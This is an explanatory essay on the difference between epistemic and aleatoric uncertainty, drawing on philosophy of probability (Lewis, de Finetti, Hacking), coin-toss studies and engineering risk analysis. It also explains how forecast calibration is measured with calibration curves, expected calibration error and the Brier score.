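# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and how calibration is tested for each

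## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and what does it mean to be calibrated?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. The same probability can express either. Suppose a person says a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads before it is tossed. Her uncertainty is aleatoric, because the toss hasn't happened yet and nothing available to her would give a better number. Then someone else tosses the coin, looks at it and covers it. If he asks her again, she will probably still say 50%, but her uncertainty is now epistemic, because the coin has already landed and she just doesn't know which way.

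The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes this demonstration in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, an essay first published in 2024. He reports that most people answer "50–50" happily before the toss and grudgingly after it. Their reluctance seems reasonable, because the same number means something different after the toss.

**Epistemic uncertainty** is uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which more information could remove. **Aleatoric uncertainty** (also written "aleatory", from the Latin word for dice) is uncertainty due to chance in the process, which remains even when the forecaster knows everything available to her. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure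 about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word.

The difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is irrelevant for a simple bet. A US panel on earthquake hazards illustrated this with a coin toss in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. A rational person should accept the same odds before and after the toss, as long as the coin stays covered. The difference starts to matter when the person can do something other than bet, such as postpone the decision, pay for information or collect more data, because these help only with epistemic uncertainty.

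Many real forecasts mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, but not which side. She has no reason to favour either side, so she gives heads a 50% chance. That is the right answer if probability measures belief, but she knows it is wrong if probability measures a property of the coin, because the coin's chance of heads is either 80% or 20%. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, a page by Cambridge statisticians, traces a version of this puzzle to Laplace.

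Tossing the coin reduces only the epistemic part of her uncertainty, which is her doubt about which coin she has. After one head, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to 80%, and her forecast of heads on the next toss becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After eight heads in ten tosses, her forecast is very nearly 80%, and more tosses won't raise it above that. Nearly all of her epistemic uncertainty is gone by then, and her remaining uncertainty about how the next toss will land is aleatoric.

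### Where the two terms come from

The pair of ideas is about as old as the mathematics of probability. The best-known account is the philosopher Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), which calls probability "Janus-faced", after the two-faced Roman god. According to Shells and Pebbles' *On Hacking’s Emergence of Probability* (2016), Hacking's earlier book on statistical inference had left him unhappy that people so rarely kept the two ideas apart. His chapter *Duality* (2006 edition) dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. In those years the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical inferences from mortality records, and the young Leibniz, then a law student, thought of applying numerical probabilities to legal problems. Graunt's numbers described how often something happens, whereas a court usually wants to know how strongly to believe that a particular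 event happened.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) follows the terms from there into risk analysis, where by the 1990s engineers were using them to sort the uncertainties in a model. For example, *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* explains that analysts assessing the safety of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear waste repository, separated the disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years (aleatory) from their own inability to determine many of the model's inputs precisely (epistemic).

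Engineers separated the two kinds of uncertainty because they wanted to know which uncertainties further work could reduce. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model might reduce it, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no way to reduce it. This definition depends a good deal on the modeller's judgement, and whether chance also exists in the world itself is still disputed. In practice the two kinds occur together, as with the unknown coin. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind loads on a building, where the wind is random but engineers know its statistics only from a limited record.

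Machine learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s and narrowed the meaning of "epistemic". *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that epistemic uncertainty in the field usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. This is one kind of missing knowledge, but a forecaster can lack many others, such as knowledge of what is under the hand.

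### Calibration

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that one case can't show whether she was wrong, because a 70% chance allows for it. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the general difficulty that a forecaster states a probability, but we observe only whether the event happens. One way around this is to collect many forecasts and compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

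**Calibration** is the match between the two. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p that she uses,

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p.$$

If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days when she gives a 60% chance of rain. This definition conditions only on the probability she stated, so it applies equally to coins that will be tossed tomorrow and to coins already tossed but hidden under a hand.

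Here is an invented record of 1,000 forecasts by someone who only ever uses five numbers.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0.15 |

The *calibration curve* (or reliability diagram) plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. This record gives five points, from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.75). A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would lie on the diagonal. Hers lie above it on the left and below it on the right, which means she is overconfident. Events she calls unlikely happen more often than she predicts, and events she calls likely happen less often.

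The **calibration error** condenses the curve into one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each group weighted by its share of the forecasts:

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.09.

On average, her stated probabilities differ from the frequencies by nine percentage points. Machine learning researchers usually call this average gap the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses ECE as its main measure and pairs it with the largest single gap (0.15 here) for applications where the worst case matters.

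Most forecasters use more than five numbers, so the analyst has to sort similar forecasts into bins and compare averages within each bin. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which evaluates language models as forecasters, uses ten bins. Binning is necessary because tiny changes in the forecasts can otherwise cause large changes in the measured calibration error. Suppose there are 1,000 covered coins, 500 of them heads up, and a forecaster says 50% for each. Her calibration error is zero. Now suppose she says 50.001% for the coins that are heads up and 49.999% for the others. If the analyst treats these as two separate groups, the frequencies are 100% and 0%, and the calibration error rises to almost 0.5, although each forecast moved by only 0.001 percentage points. Bins prevent most jumps of this kind, but a bin edge at exactly 50% would still separate the two groups.

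*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a bin and go undetected. Suppose a bin runs from 60% to 80% and holds 100 forecasts of 65%, of which 75 come true, and 100 forecasts of 75%, of which 65 come true. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the gap is zero, even though the forecaster gave the higher probability to the group that came true less often.

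Luck also produces gaps, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because 200 events that each have a 70% chance will rarely produce exactly 140 successes. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calculates the size of this effect for squared gaps. If perfectly calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected average squared gap is roughly K/(6n), where K is the number of bins and n is the number of forecasts. With ten bins and 100 forecasts, that is about 0.017, or a typical gap of 13 percentage points from luck alone.

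For the 1,000 forecasts in the table, a similar calculation gives a typical gap from luck of about 3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 and 15 points. If she had made only 100 forecasts with the same percentages, the typical gap from luck would be about 9 points, and the table would be weak evidence either way. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the number of forecasts and bins. Different papers may also measure calibration error differently. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) identifies 82 major metrics.

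### Calibrated and uninformative

Of the 1,000 events in the table, 450 happened. A second forecaster knows only this overall frequency, the *base rate*, so she says 45% every time. All her forecasts fall into one group, and 45% of the events in that group happen, so her calibration error is zero, well below the first forecaster's. But her forecasts don't distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones. The first forecaster was overconfident but did separate them, since the events she put at 90% happened 75% of the time and those she put at 10% happened 20% of the time.

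Gopalan and Hu use the same example to show that good forecasting requires more than calibration. Both the best possible forecaster, who states the true chance of every event, and the one who repeats the base rate are calibrated. Two calibrated forecasters can even give different probabilities for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because each probability is an average over a group of days and the forecasters group the days differently.

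Calibration lets a user take a forecast probability at face value. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true chance of rain does best by carrying the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, and her average loss will be what the forecasts led her to expect. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this guarantee "no surprises". The loss can still be higher than it would be with a forecaster who knew which days would be wet, since she could then avoid any loss. For example, if it rains on 45% of days and the forecast is always 45%, she carries the umbrella every day and loses 0.1 on the 55% of days that are dry, for an expected and actual average of 0.055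 a day.

### The Brier score

A measure that rewards forecasts for being informative as well as honest has to score each forecast separately. The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

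On the invented record, the overconfident forecaster's Brier score is 0.214. The base-rate forecaster's is 0.2475. The order has reversed, and rightly: being informative was worth more to the first forecaster than her miscalibration cost her. (Had she said 20%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 75% for her five groups, she would have scored 0.204, so the miscalibration cost her 0.01.)

To see what the score measures, take a single event with true chance p, meaning the probability with which the process yields the event, given a stated description of the process. The forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and she scores (q − 1)²; with probability 1 − p it doesn't and she scores q². The expected score is

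$$
\begin{aligned}
p(q-1)^2 + (1-p)q^2 &= q^2 - 2pq + p \\
&= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step adds and subtracts p². The first term, (q − p)², is the *forecast error*, the squared distance between her forecast q and the true chance p. The second, p(1 − p), is the *outcome noise*, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with chance p. For such outcomes, this matches the definition of aleatoric uncertainty that Gruber and colleagues adopt, which is the variance that remains once the available description of the case is fixed.

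Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and she says 0.9. The forecast error is 0.2² = 0.04, the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the expected score is their sum, 0.25. Computing the expected score directly gives the same answer, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she had said 0.7, the forecast error would have been zero and the expected score would have been 0.21.

No other forecast has an expected score below 0.21, because the first term can't go below zero and the second doesn't contain q. A score is called a *proper scoring rule* if stating the true chance gives the best expected result. This score wouldn't be proper without the squaring. If it were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value at p = 0.7 would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises, so the forecaster would do best by claiming 100%.

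A forecaster who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25 on each of the three coins from the beginning, but the reason differs for each coin.

| Coin | True chance of heads | Forecast error | Outcome noise | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair, not yet tossed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tossed and covered | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% to one side, side unknown | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

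The total alone, then, doesn't reveal which kind of uncertainty produced it. The table could separate them only because its true chances are stipulated.

Because q doesn't affect the noise, the only way to lower the noise is to change p by learning more about the event. Suppose that events with a 70% chance turn out to be of two equally common kinds, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart and states 0.9 or 0.5 accordingly faces an average noise of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, down from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reduction of 0.04 was noise relative to the coarser description, but relative to the finer one it is the forecast error of anyone who still says 70%.

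Sometimes a closer look removes the noise entirely. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, shows a list of numbers that runs from 116, 304, 194, 341, 224 to 775, 156 with no visible pattern. Someone who sees only the list and has to give the probability that the next number is even can hardly do better than 50%, for an expected score of 0.25. But each number is the remainder when the previous one is multiplied by 237 and divided by 971. Someone who knows this rule can work out that the next number is 74 and give a probability of 100%, for a score of zero.

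## Is the line between the two in the world or in the forecaster?

Hüllermeier's list of numbers looked random only to people who didn't know the rule behind it. Perhaps all chance is like this, and a forecaster who knew enough would have no aleatoric uncertainty left, or perhaps some uncertainty would remain however much anyone knew. Philosophers have defended both views, while many engineers think the person who builds the model decides where the line falls. The dispute matters for calibration because a forecast of 70% can match or miss the true chance only if there is a true chance.

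### Chance as part of the world

The philosopher David Lewis gives the best-known defence of objective chance in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). He distinguishes *credence*, a person's degree of belief, from *chance*, which belongs to the coin or the atom. For example, an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has about a 5.5% chance of decaying within a year. Lewis thinks it has this chance whatever anyone believes, and whether or not any other tritium atoms exist.

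His **Principal Principle** connects the two. Someone who is sure of an event's chance should believe in the event to exactly that degree:

$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E) = x.$$

Here C is a reasonable person's credence before she has any evidence, A is the event, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x. E is any other evidence she has that is *admissible*, meaning it bears on A only by giving her information about A's chance.

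Lewis applies the principle to a coin that someone will toss at noon. Suppose you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, but you also know that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Lewis says you should still give heads 50%, because the earlier tosses are only evidence about the chance, and you are already sure of the chance. (He grants that staying sure might be unreasonable.) Now suppose it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. You should be nearly certain of heads, even though you still think that the chance just before noon was 50%. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears directly on the outcome.

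If you aren't sure of the chance, you should average over the possibilities. In Lewis's example, you are 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 62%.

As a rule, Lewis counts all facts about the past as admissible, including every detail of the coin, the tosser and the surroundings. A chance is therefore the credence of a reasonable person who knows the whole past and how chances depend on it, but nothing about how the future turns out. Chances also change with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 100% once she arrives at 11:49. On this view, the chance that a coin already tossed and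 hidden under someone's hand landed heads is either 0 or 1, so any uncertainty about it must be epistemic.

Lewis also distinguishes chance from frequency. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so a 50% chance can't be the same thing as a 50% frequency. Frequencies are still evidence about chances, and more tosses make that evidence stronger.

Quantum events are the strongest candidates for chance of this kind, and Lewis gives radioactive decay as an example for readers who doubt that a coin's chance of landing heads could be exactly 50%. The philosopher Loewer describes a version of quantum mechanics in which a system's wave function (the mathematical description of its state) changes deterministically, except that at any moment it has a chance of collapsing into a narrower one. The theory's laws specify the possible futures and the chance of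 each, so the chances would be as objective as anything else in physics.

Other interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, and an observer just doesn't know which branch she is in. In Bohmian mechanics, hidden particle positions settle each result in advance. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a half-joking LessWrong post written largely with a language model, concludes that under either interpretation no uncertainty is aleatoric. One commenter replies that a forecaster is also a quantum system, and that no physical system could make the measurements and computations needed to predict the outcome. This seems right, and it means that the decay of an atom is aleatoric for every possible forecaster, even if the universe is deterministic, because none of them could get the information that would settle it.

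Lewis was less sure what makes a statement about chance true. He wanted to hold that the world contains only particular facts, such as how each toss lands, and that everything else depends on these. But suppose the chance of heads is 50% because half of all tosses, past and future, land heads. Then there is a small chance that all future tosses will land heads, which would make the chance something other than 50%. Someone who is sure the chance is 50% should therefore give this run of heads a small positive probability, by the Principal Principle, but also a probability of zero, because it contradicts what she is sure of. Lewis left the problem open in 1980. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) raise a separate difficulty, a tension between the Principal Principle and the standard assumption that conditional degrees of belief are conditional probabilities.

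### Probability as degree of belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected objective chance. He wrote in the preface to *Theory of Probability* that probability does not exist, meaning that it doesn't exist outside people's minds. In his account, a person's probability for an event is roughly the price she considers fair for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

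De Finetti then had to explain why it is useful to talk about a coin's unknown chance. The coin from the previous section lands on one side 80% of the time, but the forecaster doesn't know which side. Her probabilities for the first two tosses are 34% for two heads, 34% for two tails, 16% for heads then tails and 16% for tails then heads. These are degrees of belief about results that anyone can observe, and they don't depend on the order of the results. De Finetti called events with this property *exchangeable*. He proved that if someone treats an endless series of yes-or-no events as exchangeable, she will bet exactly as if the series had an unknown chance and she had a probability for each of its possible values. So she can use the unknown chance as a convenient summary of her beliefs, without supposing that the coin has one.

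Exchangeability also explains why people with different opinions come to agree as they watch more tosses. Their forecasts approach the observed frequency, unless their initial beliefs ruled it out. In *Bayesian chance*, Harper, Chow and Murray (2012) argue for extending Lewis's account of chance to include de Finetti's convergence results. The two positions therefore often lead to the same forecasts in practice, but they differ over what the forecasts are about.

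An older argument that probability is in the mind relies on determinism. Laplace imagined a being who knew the position of every particle and all the forces acting on it. If physics is deterministic, that being would know how a coin will land as soon as it leaves the thumb. The 50% would then describe our ignorance of the toss. This argument is the usual reason for doubting that coins and dice involve any real chance, though de Finetti's position doesn't depend on it, since people can have degrees of belief about atoms too.

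Coins obey ordinary mechanics. In the simplest model, a coin leaves the hand at some speed, turns end over end at a constant rate and returns to the same height. If it leaves at 2.45 metres per second, it spends half a second in the air. At 40 turns per second, it makes 20 full turns and lands the same way up. If it leaves 2.5% faster with the same spin, it makes 20.5 turns and lands the other way up. People can't control their thumbs this precisely. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* that in the standard model the apparent randomness comes from small variations like these.

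Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery argued in 2007 that people make a coin wobble when they toss it, so that it spends slightly more time in the air with its starting side up. They predicted that it would land on that side about 51% of the time. Bartoš and colleagues tested this by having 48 people toss 44 kinds of coin a total of 350,757 times. The participants caught the coins in the hand, recorded which side each toss started and landed on, and filmed themselves. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% credible interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. They landed heads 50.0% of the time, because the starting side varied.

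One person's coins landed on the starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 tosses, while several people showed no bias. The estimated proportion of same-side landings was 51.5% at the beginning and fell with practice. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some of them could have influenced their results, though Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely. Without the four people whose proportions were above 53%, the overall proportion of same-side landings is still 50.6%.

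Bartoš and colleagues estimate that someone who knew the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses would win about $19 on average. On comparable bets, a casino would make about $5 from an optimal blackjack player and about $27 at single-zero roulette. But knowing the starting side hardly improves the forecast. The outcome noise is 0.508 × 0.492 = 0.2499 for a forecaster who says 50.8% for the starting side, compared with 0.25 for one who says 50%.

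The data therefore support the determinist only a little, by showing that a coin toss is slightly predictable from something anyone can see. The claim that a fully informed being would be certain rests on the mechanics, and Lewis disputes even that. He points out that air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds forming and breaking between the coin and air molecules, which he takes to be a matter of chance. Commenters on the LessWrong post make the related point that chaotic systems magnify microscopic differences into large ones. One estimates that predictions of molecules in a gas would fail after 30 or 40 collisions if they ignored the gravity of a single electron moving a tiny distance at the edge of the visible universe. An air molecule collides that many times in under ten nanoseconds. It is unclear how much such effects change a coin's motion during half a second of flight.

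### A line that the modeller draws

Engineers can use Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition without waiting for physicists to settle this question. Under it, an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, so the same uncertainty can change its label. In *Position* (2025), Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci summarise the argument as it applies to a model that gathers information step by step. The uncertainty is epistemic while the modeller intends to gather more information and becomes aleatoric when she stops. If she later finds another variable worth measuring, it becomes epistemic again. On this summary, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that the label is a subjective choice by which the modeller tells others what she will try to reduce.

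The coin tosses in this table show that the chance of an outcome depends on how the toss is described. In each toss, the coin starts heads up, whether or not the forecaster knows it.

| What the forecaster may know | Chance of heads | Outcome noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone will toss an ordinary coin | 50% | 0.25 |
| The coin starts heads up | 50.8% | 0.2499 |
| It starts heads up, and the tosser is the person with the strongest bias | about 60% | 0.24 |
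| The exact speed, spin and angle of the toss (in the standard model) | 0% or 100% | 0 |

Each row gives a correct answer for someone with that information. Choosing a row doesn't let the modeller choose the number in it. For example, it took hundreds of thousands of tosses to find that coins land on their starting side 50.8% of the time. So even if the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the description, a forecast can still be wrong about the chance once the description is fixed.

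*Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) shows how variability moves from the first label to the second as prediction methods become more sophisticated. A simple model might treat the differences between sites as random scatter. A more detailed model represents the soil at each site and attributes those differences to soil properties, which the engineer may not know well. The choice of label can affect much of the work in a hazard analysis. The National Academies panel observed that handling uncertainty would take up much, if not most, of the effort under the procedure it was reviewing.

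The obvious worry about this position is that it lets modellers excuse their own ignorance. According to the LessWrong post, people use "aleatoric" for uncertainty they have allowed themselves to stop thinking about. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who labels an uncertainty aleatoric may miss a chance to reduce it with a richer model or more data. The worry is reasonable, but it mostly applies when modellers don't state which description they have chosen. They can make that choice explicit by writing "this is what remains if we don't measure the soil" instead of "this is irreducible".

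Some engineers go further towards de Finetti's view. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety (2025)* describes one interpretation in which the probabilities in a safety calculation are mainly book-keeping to make decisions consistent with the models and the available observations. This leaves open how closely the calculated probabilities of failure should match the failures engineers observe, which the paper discusses at length.

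### The chance of a single event

Many forecasts concern an event that happens only once, such as whether a particular woman will have a stroke in the next ten years. Frequentists, as Fox and Ulkumen (2011) summarize them, treat probability as a stable long-run frequency, so they have to place her in a group and count the strokes in it. But she belongs to many groups. Suppose she is 60, smokes and runs marathons, and the records of 10,000 people aged 60 look like this (the numbers are invented).

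| Group | People | Strokes within ten years | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone aged 60 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Smokers | 2,000 | 320 | 16% |
| Marathon runners | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Smokers who run marathons | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

Philosophers call this the **reference-class problem**. None of the four frequencies is wrong, and a forecaster who used any one of the groupings consistently could be well calibrated. The narrowest group may not give her true chance, because it has only eight people and luck could easily have produced its 12.5%. An even narrower group, with her exact age, genes and medical history, would contain only her. Its frequency will be 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until the ten years are over.

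The statistician Philip Dawid, in *On Individual Risk*, separates "groupist" accounts of probability, which start from frequencies in groups, from "individualist" ones, which start from the single case. A groupist has to explain how a group's frequency gives a probability for this woman. An individualist such as Lewis can say directly that she has her own chance, determined by her complete history and the laws of chance. But no doctor has her complete history, so nobody can look up this chance or compare a forecast with it. De Finetti would say that 10%, 16% and 4% are reasonable degrees of belief for people who know different things about her, and that there is no further question of which is true.

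Knowledge of frequencies is also less resilient to further information than the Principal Principle requires, as *From Chance to Credence* points out. Suppose you know that exactly five of ten tosses will land heads. Before the first toss, you should give heads 50%. But if the first nine tosses include five heads, you can be certain that the last one will be tails. Someone who knew instead that each toss had a 50% chance of heads would still say 50%, because the earlier tosses would give her no new information about the last one. The post also raises the difficulty that some events don't have many duplicates from which to take a frequency.

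Like "to the left", the woman's "true chance" of a stroke therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which facts about her count. If the description is "aged 60 and smokes", her chance is the rate of strokes among people who fit it, which is around 16% in these records. Any other differences between her and other 60-year-old smokers are then part of the noise.

### Conflicting definitions in machine learning

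Machine learning researchers need formulas for the two kinds of uncertainty, so they can't leave the terms vague. Kirchhof and colleagues reviewed the formulas and found that popular definitions contradict each other even in toy examples.

One common definition measures epistemic uncertainty by *disagreement*. A learner considers several models plausible, and her epistemic uncertainty is the extent to which their predictions differ. The usual formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 event and 0 for a certain one. It takes the entropy of the learner's overall forecast and subtracts the average entropy of the individual models' forecasts:

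$$\text{epistemic} = H(\text{overall forecast}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each model's forecast}).$$

The subtracted average is the aleatoric part. Another definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how many models could plausibly explain the data. Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms under which epistemic uncertainty falls as this set of models shrinks.

Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner who has narrowed the chance of a yes-or-no outcome to two possibilities, 0% and 100%. Her epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if measured by how much her remaining models disagree, since the two make opposite predictions. It is close to zero if measured by how many models remain, since she began with every value between 0% and 100% and has only two left. The table compares her with two other learners, and all three would give the outcome a 50% chance.

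| What the learner believes about the chance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic, by disagreement | Epistemic, by number of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is exactly 50% | 1 bit | 0 | Zero |
| It is 0% or 100%, equally likely | 0 | 1 bit (the maximum) | Close to zero |
| It could be anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | The maximum |

The middle row describes the covered coin, the standard example of epistemic uncertainty, so the disagreement formula matches ordinary usage better here. But the other definition does capture a difference between the learners. The learner in the middle row has learned almost everything about the chance, and a single observation would settle the rest, while the learner in the bottom row would need many.

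Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. Some researchers define it as the error that remains for the best model of a chosen type, even with unlimited data. Others define it as the variance of the outcome for each input, regardless of the model. Kirchhof and colleagues show the difference by fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. As a small example with invented numbers, suppose an event has a 90% chance when an input is −1 or 1 and a 10% chance when it is 0, and the three inputs are equally common. The best straight line is flat at 63%, and its expected Brier score is 0.23. The outcome variance is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at every input, so the other 0.14 comes from using a straight line for a curved relationship. That 0.14 is aleatoric by the first definition, because more data would not reduce it, but not by the second, because a better model would remove it.

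Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would still have the practical problem of measuring the two parts separately. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post from the same group, reports that Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy formula with twelve different methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for the estimates of the two parts. Inputs that scored high on one part tended to score high on the other, so the two estimates carried much the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms, but they ask researchers who use them to say exactly what they mean and what the estimate is for.

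### A definition that a test can use

A calibration test can go ahead without settling whether the world contains chance. It is enough to fix the information that the forecaster may use and to call whatever uncertainty remains aleatoric. If I is the allowed information, the true chance of an event A is

$$p = P(A \mid I),$$

and the forecaster's epistemic uncertainty is her doubt about p, or about anything else that I would settle. For a coin toss, I might include the starting side but not the speed, so that p is 50.8%. For a language model that picks its words at random, I would have to include the settings that control the sampling.

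*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that experiments can reduce, so the line depends on which experiments are available. The paper also shows how easily researchers can misclassify uncertainty without such a rule. Hou and colleagues (2024) measured how much a language model's uncertainty about an ambiguous question falls when the model gets a clarification. They called this uncertainty aleatoric because it came from the data, yet they proposed to reduce it by asking the user.

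Kirchhof and colleagues think the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty loses its meaning in conversations where a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. In their example, a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The chatbot's uncertainty about the country looks irreducible given the question, but a follow-up question would remove it. A tester can deal with this by stating in advance whether the chatbot may ask one. The uncertainty about the country is epistemic if the chatbot may ask, and aleatoric if it has to answer from the question alone.

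A drawback of the working definition is that uncertainty about the covered coin still counts as aleatoric after the toss if the tester forbids anyone to lift the hand. Lewis would object that the coin has already landed, so its chance is 0 or 1. The tester can accept this objection and still use 50% as the reference value, since nobody who follows the rules could do better.

The tester also has to distinguish what a forecaster has been told from what the forecaster has worked out. Suppose the tester shows a forecaster Hüllermeier's list of numbers but not the rule. A patient forecaster could probably find the rule from the numbers alone. In that case her uncertainty about the next number is epistemic, even if the list looks random to her, because the numbers she was given already determine the next one.

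## Why is calibration easier to test on facts than on chance?

A calibration test compares many stated probabilities with what turned out to be true, which is easier with facts because the answers already exist. If a tester asks for the probability that absinthe is a precious stone, she can look up the answer (it is a liqueur). If she asks for the probability of rain tomorrow and is told 70%, she has to wait a day for the outcome, and even then she can't tell from it whether 70% was right.

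Factual questions already have answers, so a tester can grade thousands of them at once, on unrelated subjects. A forecaster knows some of these subjects well and others hardly at all. He may be certain that Bonn is in Germany, think that Hyderabad is probably larger than Islamabad, and have no idea what the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel is. His forecasts therefore spread over the whole probability scale, giving the calibration curve points along its full length.

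The tester also never needs to know a true chance. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, starts from de Finetti's view that no correct probability exists for a forecast to match. A tester can still assess forecasters by checking which statements were true and counting them. A fully informed person would have given each statement either 0% or 100%, and the answer key shows which. As with the covered coin, the whole Brier score for a fact is forecast error, whereas the score for a chance event also contains outcome noise.

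It matters that the questions are unrelated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about when someone whose forecasts obey the rules of probability should expect to be calibrated. They should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they should expect to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent.

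Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, but not which side, and someone tosses it 100 times without showing her the results. She should say 50% for heads every time. But heads will come up on about 80% or about 20% of the tosses, so she should expect a gap of around 30 points between her forecasts and the results, even though she has made no mistake. With 100 separate coins like this, each tossed once, about half would land heads and the gap would be small. Questions about facts can have the same problem, since a hundred questions about one country might all depend on a single mistaken belief, but a tester who writes a quiz can easily include questions on different subjects.

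### The objection from dice

Rolling a die 600 times can also give a calibration curve. If a forecaster says that each roll has a one in six chance of being a six, the tester expects about 100 sixes, give or take about 9 from luck, and compares the observed frequency with 16.7%. She can add points to the curve by asking for the probability of an even number (50%) or of anything but a one (83%). She doesn't need to know the true chance for any single roll.

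Testers can check calibration on chance events in aggregate, as meteorologists have done for decades. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, weather forecasters typically have several years of practice at stating probabilities and are quite well calibrated, unlike most of the other people in their review.

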